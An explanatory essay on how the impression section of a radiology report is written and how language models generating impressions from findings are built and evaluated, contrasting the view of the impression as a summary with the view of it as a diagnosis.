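# Writing the impression of a radiology report from its findings: synthesis, diagnosis and how to assess them

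## What a radiology report contains and what the impression is for

A radiology report gives the results of an X-ray, CT scan, MRI scan or other imaging examination. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, writes it for the referring clinician, the doctor who ordered the examination and has to decide what to do next. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a letter of May 1896 in which William Morton of New York went through an abdominal radiograph for a colleague, listing the bones he could see and noting the absence of kidney stones. Brady considers the letter little different in structure and content from today's prose reports.

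A radiology report first describes what the images show (the findings) and then explains what this means for the patient (the impression). Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write text in reply to an instruction, can now draft the impression from the findings. Whether they do it well depends partly on what an impression is supposed to be. The people who write, read and automate impressions do not all agree on this.

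### The parts of a report

Headings vary between hospitals, but most reports follow roughly the same order. The indication gives the reason for the examination and the patient's relevant history. The technique section describes how the staff made the images, for instance whether they injected a contrast agent. The comparison section lists any priors, which are relevant earlier examinations of the same patient. The findings follow, organ by organ or in paragraphs. The impression comes last and gives a diagnosis, or a list of diseases that could explain the findings (a differential diagnosis), often with a recommendation such as a further scan or a biopsy.

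*All About Your Radiology Report*, a guide for patients on RadiologyInfo.org, has a sample that shows how much happens between the last two parts. The patient is a 64-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer and new abdominal pain, and she has had a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. The findings take eleven lines. Most of them are normal; the exceptions include a missing gallbladder, some wear in the spine, a probably fatty liver and kidney lesions too small to characterise. The impression takes three lines:

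- nothing on the scan accounts for the pain;
- the kidney lesions are probably benign cysts and need no further work-up;
- the liver looks fatty.

The impression omits the gallbladder and the spine, but it also adds information that is not in the findings. None of the eleven lines of findings mentions pain, so the radiologist had to compare them with the indication to write the impression's opening line. The advice to leave the cysts alone is also new. Radiologists use the term "synthesis" for this step from separate observations to a joint interpretation ranked by importance.

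The findings can also contain interpretation, such as "probable" fatty liver. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for an impression in any report that is not brief, but allows interpretations to appear anywhere in it. A model that receives only the findings may therefore receive much of the diagnosis or none of it, depending on the radiologist's habits.

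When the indication gives a well-defined clinical question, a radiologist may be able to offer a few likely explanations instead of a textbook list, according to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025). Radiologists often don't get one. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen (2024) asked radiologists at that Johannesburg hospital whether they were satisfied with the patient history on request forms, and none of the 25 who answered agreed that they were.

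### Who reads which part

A common argument for automating impressions is that many clinicians read nothing else. Zhang, Ding and colleagues introduced the task to computer science in *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (2018), where they wrote that over 50% of referring physicians read only the impression. They cited a 1988 Canadian article and COVER, a 2011 survey of Belgian and Dutch clinicians.

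COVER does not support the figure. Jan Bosmans, who led that survey, later helped repeat it at a university hospital in Manila. *C.O.V.E.R.* (Choa and Bosmans, 2018) reports the Manila answers beside the European ones. Among the European clinicians, 66.8% disagreed with the statement "I usually only read the conclusion of a radiology report". In Manila, 64.9% disagreed and 27.3% agreed.

Other surveys also put the share below half, but their results vary widely. In Johannesburg, Thormahlen and colleagues found that 19.9% of clinicians read only the closing comment (the paper's running text gives 67.1%, but that is the share who disagreed). Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, found a share of 39.0% among 59 clinicians in neurology, neurosurgery and ear, nose and throat medicine at a Zurich hospital; another 59.3% said they usually read everything. In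 the largest and newest survey, from France, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, asked 1,253 physicians about CT and MRI reports, and 17.4% said they read the conclusion alone.

Most clinicians do not always read the whole report. Kassab and colleagues give a figure of 60.3%, but this combines the 28.5% who read the entire report with the 31.8% who decide whether to read the findings based on the conclusion. If the impression sounds unremarkable, that second group may miss a worrying line in the findings. *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports* (2020) has a similar middle group, with 37.4% who read the conclusion and skim the rest. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and co-author of the 2018 paper, put the share who read the entire report at 38%, in a conference talk that Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology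 Report Best Practices* (2016) covered.

All of these results are self-reported, and clinicians may well overstate how thoroughly they read reports. In the French survey, only 7.4% of the 16,983 people invited replied, 15,000 of the invitations went to a single Facebook group for residents, and 71% of respondents were under 35. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the order is more reliable. In that survey, 81% said they always read the conclusion, compared with 37.5% for the findings and 20.8% for the indication.

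The impression also ends up in more records than the rest of the report. Of the French respondents, 55.7% copy it word for word into their own records, rising to 88.9% among emergency physicians. An error in the impression can therefore persist in those records.

Reading habits also differ by specialty. Roughly three in ten French surgeons said they look at the images and skip the report, compared with about one in twenty physicians in medical specialties. In the COVER data, 99% of general practitioners read most of the reports they receive, while 48% of orthopaedic surgeons seldom read them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Tailor radiology reports to recipients to save time and money*. The abstract by Bosmans, Weyler and colleagues, in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, lists only 25 orthopaedic surgeons, so that 48% is twelve people. Patients now read reports too, and many can open them online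 as soon as the radiologist signs them, sometimes before their own doctor has seen them.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist dictates the findings "patchy opacity at the right lung base, no effusion" for a patient's chest radiograph.

An opacity is an area that looks whiter than normal lung because it contains less air. The Common Vein's *Opacity in the Lungs* describes it as a general term for when the radiologist cannot be more specific. Consolidation is a narrower term, meaning that fluid or some other material has replaced the air in the alveoli, the tiny sacs where the lung exchanges gas. Bankier et al. (2024), in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*, class it as a descriptor, a term that does not indicate which disease is responsible. Atelectasis is a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in which the tissue loses air, becomes denser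 and takes up less room. Pneumonia is a disease, an infection of the lung, rather than an appearance. It often shows up as consolidation, but other diseases can produce consolidation too. An effusion, which this patient does not have, is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

Here are three impressions that somebody might write from those findings:

- "Patchy opacity at the right lung base."
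- "Right basal opacity, which could be atelectasis, pneumonia or aspiration."
- "Right basal pneumonia."

The version that repeats the finding is wrong only if the finding is wrong, but it tells the clinician nothing new. The differential diagnosis adds medical knowledge by listing conditions that tend to look like this, and leaves the choice to someone who can examine the patient. In the version that states pneumonia, the radiologist makes that choice. The three possibilities in the differential overlap, because aspiration (inhaling food, liquid or other material) can itself lead to collapse or infection.

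That choice may be right for a patient with a fever and a productive cough, and many radiologists would write something close to it. But the same nine words of findings could describe a patient without fever on the day after abdominal surgery. Atelectasis would then be the better guess, and a course of antibiotics might treat an infection that is not there.

### What the model receives and what it writes

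An AI system for this task takes the text of the findings, sometimes with the indication and information about prior examinations, and generates the text of an impression. Zhang and colleagues, who believed they were the first to attempt this, defined the task formally. In their definition, $x$ is the sequence of words in the findings, $x^b$ is the words of the background (the indication, the technique and the comparison), and $y$ is the impression. The system looks for the $y$ that maximises $P(y \mid x, x^b)$, the probability of an impression given both texts. It estimates that probability from past reports, in their case 87,127 radiograph reports from Stanford Hospital.

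One of their examples shows why writing the impression requires the background as well as the findings. A patient had radiographs of the left ankle, all normal. The findings covered the bones, joint spaces and soft tissues, but only the background specified which ankle it was. A model that received the findings alone wrote "normal right ankle." Their own model, which also processed the background, got the side right.

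Their network was small by today's standards and learned the task from scratch. Developers can now just give an LLM an instruction and the findings. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, in this case pairs of findings and impressions from real reports.

Generated impressions are often judged by ROUGE scores or reader studies. ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a generated impression shares with the reference impression, the one the original radiologist wrote. In a reader study, clinicians rate or compare texts, usually without knowing who wrote them. In a small study by Zhang and colleagues, one radiologist compared 100 pairs of human and generated impressions, with each pair shown in random order. The radiologist called 51 pairs roughly equal, preferred the human version in 33 and preferred the generated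 one in 16. The paper accurately reports that 67% of the generated impressions were at least as good as the human ones, but when the radiologist had a preference, it was for the human version about twice as often.

Writing a whole report from the images is a different task from writing an impression from the findings, although news coverage and even some papers conflate the two. An image-to-report system has to detect an opacity before it can interpret it, and it can miss one or invent one. A findings-to-impression system works from the radiologist's written findings and has no access to the radiograph. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, the system cannot recover it, and if the radiologist wrote "opacity" where "collapse" would have been justified, the system works from "opacity". Its own mistakes are in interpretation, emphasis and wording. A good or bad result for one kind of system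 is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Three views of the impression

Zhang and colleagues use "summary" and "impression" interchangeably. On this view, the impression is a shorter version of the findings that keeps what matters, and the model should add nothing the findings do not support. Repeating "patchy opacity at the right lung base" would then be acceptable, though dull, while changing it to "right basal pneumonia" would be making up a diagnosis.

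Others see the impression as a diagnosis. Brady quotes Charles Enfield, a Kentucky radiologist who complained in 1923 that a report without the meaning of its findings "tells much, yet almost nothing". The American College of Radiology also wants a specific diagnosis when one is possible. By this standard, an impression that merely repeats the finding is inadequate, and the question is whether the evidence justifies naming pneumonia or only listing possible diagnoses.

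Radiologists can also write the impression for a particular reader. Bosmans and colleagues concluded from their survey that radiologists should tailor the report to the clinician who requested it. A general practitioner may need the differential diagnosis and advice on what to do next, while an orthopaedic surgeon who has already looked at the images may need neither.

For many normal examinations, the three views lead to much the same sentence. They differ on harder cases, where evidence can help address the disagreement. One question is whether the written findings contain enough to reach a diagnosis, or whether the model has to guess at what the radiologist knew. Another is whether writing "pneumonia" for an unexplained opacity is an error, and whether leaving it out is one. If clinicians disagree about which impression is better, it is unclear what a reader study measures, and an automatic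 score that rewards resemblance to one radiologist's wording may not measure the synthesis at all. In practice, it also matters whether a radiologist who reviews the draft before signing it will notice when it is wrong.

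## The view that an impression is a summary of the findings

The best argument for treating the impression as a summary is that a reader can check it against the findings. If the model adds nothing to what the radiologist wrote, every statement in the impression is supported by a line in the findings. Checking this requires no images or patient record, and only modest medical knowledge. In the running example, "right basal pneumonia" fails the check even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. The rule is practical because whoever applies it doesn't need to know the true diagnosis, which may take days to establish.

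The rule also leaves the medical judgement with the radiologist, who has seen the images. The check works in reverse too, since a finding with no counterpart in the impression may be an omission, which matters to readers who skip the findings. Flint (2025), in *Radiology Report Risk Avoidance Reminder*, warned emergency physicians that they can miss important information in the body of the report if they just glance at the impression on a busy shift.

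The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) calls the section "Summary (or Impression)" in its *Standard Radiology Report Headings*. Developers still write this view into their instructions to LLMs. A prompt in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) tells the model to base the impression "exclusively" on the report text.

### The 2018 model

Automating the impression as a summary goes back to Zhang and colleagues, who wanted a model to write the text that "best summarizes the salient and clinically significant findings". They chose the task because writing impressions takes time and repeats much of what the radiologist has just dictated, and because radiologists sometimes forget a crucial finding. They collected Stanford's radiograph reports from 2000 to 2014, kept the twelve most common body parts and took at most 10,000 reports for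 each. They trained the model on 60,990 of these reports, tested it on 17,425 and used the rest for tuning.

Under the checking rule, the safest summariser is one that only copies whole sentences from the findings. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these "extractive" programs, and both did badly. In one case, the radiologist described widened loops of small bowel on an abdominal radiograph, consistent with an obstruction. The extractive program picked a sentence about wires left in the patient's breastbone by earlier surgery. That sentence was accurate and easy to trace, but it was no help in treating an obstruction.

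LexRank, the better of the two programs, scored 28.49 on ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the generated and reference impressions, allowing gaps, and relates its length to the length of both texts. A perfect match scores 100. A neural network that could also write its own words scored 45.07. Some of that gap is probably due to style. Radiologists write more tersely in the impression than in the findings, as Zhang, Merck and colleagues suggested in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019), so a sentence copied whole from the findings loses points for being wordy.

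### Copying and generating

That network was a pointer-generator, which See, Liu and Manning introduced in *Get To The Point* (2017) for summarising news articles. Earlier networks could only generate words from a fixed vocabulary, and they tended to replace uncommon words with common ones. In one example, a sentence about a government that could "thwart criminals" became one about a government that could "destabilize nigeria's economy". A similar error in the name of a bone or a tumour would be dangerous, so it helps if the network can copy the word from the findings.

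It writes an impression as follows:

1. An encoder turns each word $x_i$ of the findings into a list of numbers, $h_i$, which represents that word in its context.
2. A decoder produces the impression one word at a time. Its state at step $t$, written $s_t$, depends on the words it has produced so far.
3. The network compares $s_t$ with every $h_i$ and gives each word of the findings a weight, $a_i^t$. These weights, which researchers call attention, add up to 1.
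4. From $s_t$ and the weighted average of the $h_i$, the network calculates $P_{\text{vocab}}$, a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
5. From the same two quantities and the previous word, it calculates $p_{\text{gen}}$, the probability that it will generate the next word instead of copying it.

The probability that the next word is some word $w$ is then a mixture of copying and generating:

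$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,C(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

Here $C(w)$ is the total attention at this step on every occurrence of $w$ in the findings. If $w$ doesn't occur there, $C(w)$ is zero and the word can only come from the vocabulary.

Some invented numbers for the running example show the effect of $p_{\text{gen}}$. Suppose the network has written "right basal" and is about to produce the next word. The vocabulary part gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.5 and "opacity" 0.2, while 0.8 of the attention is on the word "opacity" in the findings. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.3, "opacity" gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and "pneumonia" gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.9, "opacity" falls to 0.26 and "pneumonia" rises to 0.45. Changing $p_{\text{gen}}$ alone therefore switches the network from restating the finding to making a diagnosis.

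Training teaches the network to compute $p_{\text{gen}}$ by adjusting all of its weights to make the words that radiologists wrote more probable. If radiologists often wrote "pneumonia" in the impression after "opacity" in the findings, the network learns to do the same. The formula doesn't require the findings to support a generated word, so even the model that started the field was only partly a summariser. Zhang and colleagues said that some impressions need conclusions in new words, and they counted phrases like "negative study" among the model's strengths.

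In practice, such networks may copy heavily. On news articles, See and colleagues found that $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged 0.17 at test time and that their final model copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human summarisers.

Copying doesn't guarantee a true statement, either. In one report in the 2019 paper, airspace disease in the right middle lobe, visible on earlier radiographs, "is no longer evident". A pointer-generator wrote that "right middle lobe airspace disease could represent atelectasis, aspiration or pneumonia." The network copied the name of the abnormality from the findings but left out that it had gone. A check that only matches words would miss this error, so the reader has to compare whole statements, including any "no" or "no longer".

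### Why the background got its own encoder

When Zhang and colleagues also gave the network the background, by simply putting that text before the findings in one input sequence, ROUGE-L fell from 45.07 to 44.05. They presumed that the network could not distinguish the two texts well enough and so represented both badly.

They therefore gave the background a separate encoder. It weights the background words by their relevance to the findings as a whole and condenses them into a single vector, $b$, which the decoder receives at every step. The network still copies only from the findings, but the background influences which words it chooses. This raised ROUGE-L to 47.06, about two points above the plain pointer-generator.

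In the left ankle example from the previous section, the word "left" was not in the findings, so the improved model could not have copied it. The model correctly generated the word under the influence of the background. A reader who applied the checking rule, accepting only statements with a source in the findings, would have to reject the correct side. The summary view is more plausible if the background counts as part of the source text, though the reader then has more to check.

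The gain did not carry over to another hospital. In *Ontology-Aware Clinical Abstractive Summarization* (2019), MacAvaney, Sotudeh and colleagues ran the same code on 41,066 reports from MedStar Georgetown University Hospital, which covered CT scans as well as radiographs. The background encoder raised ROUGE-L only from 35.45 to 35.68 and slightly lowered another ROUGE score. MacAvaney and colleagues suspected that the hospitals differ in what they put in the background and what they consider worth including in an impression.

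### The error table and the "30%"

The blind comparison showed which impressions one radiologist preferred, but not what was wrong with the generated ones. For 100 other reports, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each generated impression with the reference impression and labelled its faults. An impression could have more than one fault.

| Label | Impressions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Good summary | 63 |
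| Missing critical information | 24 |
| Inaccurate or spurious information | 8 |
| Redundant | 4 |
| Ungrammatical | 6 |

Later papers describe these results more harshly. According to the 2019 paper, which shares three of its five authors with the original, the earlier work found factual errors or inconsistencies in "about 30%" of outputs, which made such a system unusable in practice. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) repeated the figure, giving it as 30% of generated summaries with factual errors.

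The table supports that figure only if omissions count as factual errors. The 37 faulty impressions had 42 labels between them, so some had more than one. At most 10 were only redundant or ungrammatical, so between 27 and 32 were inaccurate, missing something critical, or both, which fits "about 30%". If omissions don't count, only 8 impressions were inaccurate or spurious, and adding every redundant or ungrammatical one brings the total to at most 18.

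It is reasonable to count omissions as errors, because an impression that leaves out a fracture can harm the patient as much as one that invents a fracture. The fact-checking method in the 2019 paper penalises both equally. But readers told that 30% of outputs were factually wrong will probably assume that the model made things up, when most of its errors were omissions.

The labels are also debatable. One patient had a highly comminuted (badly shattered) fracture of the upper arm bone at the shoulder and a likely fracture of the scapula (shoulder blade). The model generated "highly comminuted fracture of the scapular body and likely fracture of the scapular body." Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of redundancy, but it also places the worse fracture in the wrong bone and omits the broken arm. They may have given it the other labels as well, since they allowed several.

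In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) misreported the blind comparison in the opposite direction, writing that radiologists had rated the generated impressions as equivalent to human ones in 67% of cases. Only one radiologist did the rating, and the 67 includes the 16 pairs in which that radiologist rated the generated version better.

### How later systems chose what to keep

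Because omissions were the most common fault, much of the later work focused on choosing which findings to include. Even a plain summary requires medical knowledge to make that choice. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model without chest reports, it reached a ROUGE-L of only 30.38 on chest reports. A model trained without knee reports still reached 47.49 on knee reports, presumably because its training data included ankles and elbows. They also tested the original model on chest reports from Indiana University. One patient had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, and the findings described emphysema and scarring in the lungs. The model's impression included stable changes from earlier surgery and the absence of a collapsed lung, both from the findings, but omitted the lung disease that might explain the hypoxia.

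MacAvaney and colleagues matched the findings against medical ontologies, which are organised vocabularies of medical terms, to pick out important words for the network. One of these ontologies, RadLex, has 68,534 radiological terms. A second encoder processed the matching terms and passed the result to the decoder. ROUGE-L rose from 35.45 to 37.02. A radiologist who scored 100 reports found the impressions more complete, with critical errors in 5% of them, compared with 8% for the plain pointer-generator and none for the human impressions. The model sometimes confused left and right when the findings mentioned both sides. It also performed poorly when the findings used a word that RadLex lacks, such as "twisting" for torsion.

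Radiologists don't carry every medical term from the findings into the impression, so Sotudeh, Goharian and Filice (2020), in *Attend to Medical Ontologies*, added a step that predicts which ones they will. They labelled each RadLex term in past findings by whether it reappeared in the impression, trained a classifier on those labels and passed only the likely terms to the summariser. This defines an important term as one that radiologists tend to copy. On a large public collection of chest radiograph reports, ROUGE-L rose from 50.72 with all the terms to 51.81 with the selected ones. Two radiologists and a medical student then rated 100 impressions. The generated and human versions both got full marks for accuracy in 71% of cases, but for completeness in only 62%. Sotudeh and colleagues think this is probably because deciding which findings matter is subjective or depends on where the radiologist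 trained. If so, there may be no single correct selection for a model to learn.

A list of terms doesn't record which words belong together, and "moderate" is useful only if it stays attached to "left effusion". *Word Graph Guided Summarization for Radiology Findings* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2021) connects such words in a graph. It links neighbouring words within a term, observations with their modifiers, and words that are grammatically related in the sentence. The grammatical links helped most. The better of the paper's versions raised ROUGE-L modestly, from 45.47 to 46.68.

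Xie and colleagues left the writing alone and worked on the choice between drafts. Their system generates ten candidate impressions and extracts the facts from each: an observation or body part, whether it is present, absent or uncertain, and whether it is linked to anything else. Another model predicts, from the facts in the findings, which facts the radiologist's impression would contain. The system then picks the candidate that best matches the prediction, with a score of

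$$\frac{2\,|T_C \cap T'_Y|}{|T_C| + |T'_Y|}$$

where $T_C$ is the set of facts in the candidate and $T'_Y$ the predicted set.

They also tested the simpler option of picking the candidate whose facts best match the findings, which is close to what the summary view implies. This did worse than not reranking at all. On a scale of 0 to 100 for agreement with the facts in the reference impression, taking the most probable candidate, as is usual, scored 44.3, matching the findings scored 38.2, and matching the predicted facts scored 53.2. A perfect choice among the ten candidates would have scored 60.1. The score measures agreement with one radiologist, not truth, and it can be too strict. For example, "Normal chest radiographic examination" scored zero against "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process". Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best impression is the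 one closest to the findings, since radiologists leave most findings out and a system has to learn which ones to omit.

### What replaced these models, and the recommendations they missed

LLMs have since replaced these systems. They have a broad medical vocabulary and don't need a special mechanism to copy rare words. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both already about two years old, on writing impressions of CT scans of the lung arteries from the findings, with and without examples. Phadke and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor Rad AI, describe commercial drafting systems as widely deployed. LLMs also do more than summarise. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested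 ten of them on deriving diagnoses from written findings.

The 2018 error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. *RadTimeline* (2026) cites an early LLM from 2023 that generally caught the critical findings but occasionally made up details or assumed a medical history that was not in the report. Newer models are more faithful, at least on the related task of rewriting impressions for patients. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely invented anything. Across the six models in that test, descriptive terms, anatomical modifiers and expressions of confidence caused more problems than disease names.

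Zhang and colleagues' model tended to miss the follow-up procedures that radiologists had recommended, a limit that better models do not remove. They explained that these procedures are often not in the findings, and that recommending them takes considerable understanding of the examination and of medicine. Some of the 24 impressions with missing information may well have lacked such recommendations, because they were compared with what the radiologist wrote and not with the findings.

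Recommendations are a normal part of the impression, even for people who call it a summary. RSNA describes its "Summary (or Impression)" as a list of key observations "including any recommendations". In the prompt that restricts the LLM to the report text, the impression is also supposed to give the referring doctor a clear basis for deciding on further management. In the running example, the radiologist might want another radiograph after treatment to make sure that the opacity has gone, but the nine words of findings don't mention one. The model therefore can't include the advice the radiologist would have written without the impression failing the check that made a summary attractive.

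## The view that an impression is a diagnosis

If an impression is a diagnosis, it can include advice that never appeared in the findings, because the radiologist's job is to add something. *Components of a Radiology Report*, from Brigham and Women's Hospital, tells radiologists to give a likely or differential diagnosis that relates to the indication, and "not merely a restatement of the findings!" In *Fuzzy precision*, an editorial about bad reporting habits, the radiologist Mirvis (2015) calls such repetition a pet peeve but admits to it too. Mirvis writes that the impression "translates those findings into a diagnosis", or at least gets closer to one, and that repeating the findings wastes every reader's time.

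On this view, the radiologist should give the diagnosis because someone has to. A clinician who receives "patchy opacity at the right lung base" still has to decide whether to treat the patient for pneumonia. If the radiologist doesn't interpret the opacity, the task falls to a doctor who has less training in reading images and may never have opened these ones. Leaving out the diagnosis makes the impression easier to check without making the patient any safer.

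Repetition can also be a sign that the radiologist is unsure. A contributor to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, observed that radiologists who feel insecure about the significance of their many findings are the most tempted to list them all again. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) quotes Michael Rothman, whose reports grew longer with the number of abnormalities, but whose conclusions varied in length depending on how well Rothman understood them.

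### What professional bodies and clinicians ask for

*Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) compares guidelines from six professional bodies. Five of the bodies want radiologists to answer the clinical question and give a differential diagnosis where one is needed. The sixth guideline, from Hong Kong, is mostly about timeliness and methods of communication. The Canadian Association of Radiologists was the bluntest, advising its members in 2010 to avoid "descriptive reporting that offers no opinion".

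In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2018) included an audit with a target that 100% of reports describing an abnormality should offer a tentative or differential diagnosis. The 2025 edition has no such target. In it, the college asks radiologists to "aim to provide" a single or differential diagnosis, to explain how the clinician could narrow down a differential, and to avoid repeating the body of the report unnecessarily.

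These guidelines record what radiologists consider good practice, and for most of them Farmer and colleagues could not establish how the writers chose what to include. The guidelines are therefore weaker support for naming a disease in the impression than evidence that patients do better when it is named.

Surveys of clinicians support the same view as the guidelines. In Johannesburg, Thormahlen and colleagues found that 129 of 144 clinicians (89.6%) prefer a diagnosis in the final comment, and 133 of 145 disagreed that they prefer findings without a comment. In *Radiology report format preferred by requesting physicians*, a survey at a university hospital, 89% of 99 physicians wanted reports to include a diagnostic impression. Reschke, Booz and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking radiology reports*, asked 258 referring physicians in Germany what information reports most often lack. The most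 common answer was the diagnosis (39%), followed by recommendations for further tests or follow-up (23%), according to Radiology Business' *4 takeaways from a survey of hundreds of referrers*.

The Johannesburg clinicians could easily say they wanted a diagnosis, because the questionnaire attached no drawback to it. They did not have to say whether they would still want one if it were wrong one time in five.

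In their survey, 24 of 26 radiologists said that they answer the clinical question if the request form contains one, but only 41 of 144 clinicians agreed that the report always answers it. The word "always" may explain part of that gap. The German physicians most often blamed incomplete reports on radiologists' poor understanding of the clinical context, while the Johannesburg radiologists were unhappy with the patient histories they received. Both groups may be complaining about the same missing information, which a radiologist needs more for a diagnosis than for a summary.

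### From the findings to an impression

The Royal College of Radiologists said in 2018 that a radiologist's report is a medical opinion and "NOT an automated measurement". In its account, the radiologist starts with the request form, reviews the new images, previous imaging and the patient's medical information, and then advises the clinician. Synthesis begins once the radiologist has made the observations.

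Radiologists group the observations that belong together. In the running example, these are the opacity and the absence of an effusion, which makes it more likely that the cause of the opacity is in the lung itself. If the radiologist had also described a raised right diaphragm, that would belong in the same group, because the diaphragm can move up when part of the lung collapses. The opacity and the raised diaphragm together would favour atelectasis more than the opacity alone does. McCoubrie warns that structured reports can artificially separate related processes, in which case whoever writes the impression has to reconnect them.

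Other observations can stay in the findings. Brady quotes a description of reporting as trying to "winnow the relevant and important from the insignificant". An old, healed rib fracture on the same radiograph is irrelevant to a cough. But if the indication were chest pain after a fall, the clinician would want to know about the ribs, so relevance depends on the clinical question as well as the finding.

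The radiologist then weighs the possible causes against the history. In the running example, fever would favour pneumonia, recent surgery would favour atelectasis, and trouble swallowing would favour aspiration. The Royal College of Radiologists listed "pre-test clinical probability", meaning how likely the disease was before anyone looked at the images, as one of the things to take into account. *Guide to the radiology report* (2002) had already recommended using probability where relevant.

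The impression should also make clear how certain the diagnosis is. The college warned radiologists to assume that clinicians will act on a definitive diagnosis, so writing "pneumonia" rather than "probable pneumonia" may affect treatment.

If the clinician asked whether the patient has pneumonia, the impression should answer that question. *How to create a great radiology report* (Hartung, Bickle and colleagues, 2020) advises radiologists to begin with the diagnosis they favour and leave out anything irrelevant to it, according to Health Imaging's *Creating a better radiology report*. An impression that follows this advice would open with "probable right basal pneumonia" rather than "patchy opacity", so the clinician doesn't have to wait for the answer.

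The impression may then recommend a next step. The Royal College of Radiologists discourages stock phrases such as "clinical correlation advised" and wants radiologists to explain which non-imaging results could change the interpretation, and how. In the running example, the radiologist might say that a blood test for inflammation would help to distinguish pneumonia from simple atelectasis. Even radiologists who want a diagnosis disagree about how much advice to give. Mirvis wondered whether advice on further tests exceeds a radiologist's mandate. McCoubrie considers guidance vital, but warns against recommending another scan instead of making a decision.

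### The same opacity in two patients

A short calculation makes it clear how much the history matters. The likelihood ratio of a finding measures how much more often it occurs in people with a disease than in people without it:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{opacity} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{opacity} \mid \text{no pneumonia})}$$

If $p$ is the probability of pneumonia before the radiograph, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability afterwards, $p'$, by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio:

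$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = LR \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it have a patchy basal opacity. The likelihood ratio is then 3.

| | Day after abdominal surgery, no fever | Fever and productive cough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the radiograph | 10% | 60% |
| Odds before | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Odds after (× 3) | 0.33 | 4.5 |
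| Probability after the radiograph | 25% | 82% |

Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 1,000 people like the surgical patient, 100 have pneumonia, and 60 of those have the opacity. Of the 900 without pneumonia, 180 also have the opacity. So 60 of the 240 people with the opacity have pneumonia, which is 25%.

"Probable right basal pneumonia" is a fair impression for the patient with a fever, but a better one for the surgical patient would be "right basal opacity, probably atelectasis after recent surgery; pneumonia less likely". The findings are worded identically for both, so a model that received only the findings could not tell the two patients apart.

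The true difference may be larger, because the table uses the same likelihood ratio for both patients. Atelectasis is common after abdominal surgery, so many surgical patients have opacities without pneumonia. If 40% of surgical patients without pneumonia had an opacity, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability of pneumonia to 14%.

Findings can also support a diagnosis more strongly than they do here. In the Brigham and Women's Hospital guide, a sample patient with fever and shortness of breath has an opacity that was not there six days earlier. It contains an air bronchogram, where air-filled airways stand out against the dense lung around them. Both details make pneumonia more likely, but the sample impression is still only "Probable right lower lobe pneumonia."

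If the radiologist uses the history, the clinician may count it twice. Suppose the fever and cough raised the second patient's probability of pneumonia from 10% to 60%, multiplying the odds by 13.5. A clinician might think "probable pneumonia" was based on the image alone and add the fever and cough again. That would multiply the odds of 4.5 by another 13.5 and bring the probability to about 98%. The radiologist can guard against this by giving the reason, as in "probable pneumonia, given the fever and cough".

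### Whether a diagnosis claims too much

One objection is that nobody can see an infection on a radiograph. McCoubrie agrees that findings are often not definitive and are rarely specific to one disease (pathognomonic). In the example, about 18 in 100 patients would not have pneumonia even with a fever and a cough. The clinician can examine the patient, order blood tests and see what happens over the next few days, so perhaps the radiologist should describe the opacity and leave the diagnosis to the clinician.

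This works well against "right basal pneumonia", which remains an overcall if the opacity is the only evidence, but less well against "probable right basal pneumonia", which is a claim about likelihood. Such wording is calibrated if the stated certainty matches how often the diagnosis is right. If "probable" means an 80% chance, about 80 of every 100 patients with that impression should have pneumonia, and the radiologist was not necessarily wrong to write it for the other 20.

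The drawback of this view is that calibration is hard to check. A reader can compare a summary with its findings in a minute, but cannot tell from one report whether "probable" was justified. Judging that requires many reports and a record of what each patient turned out to have.

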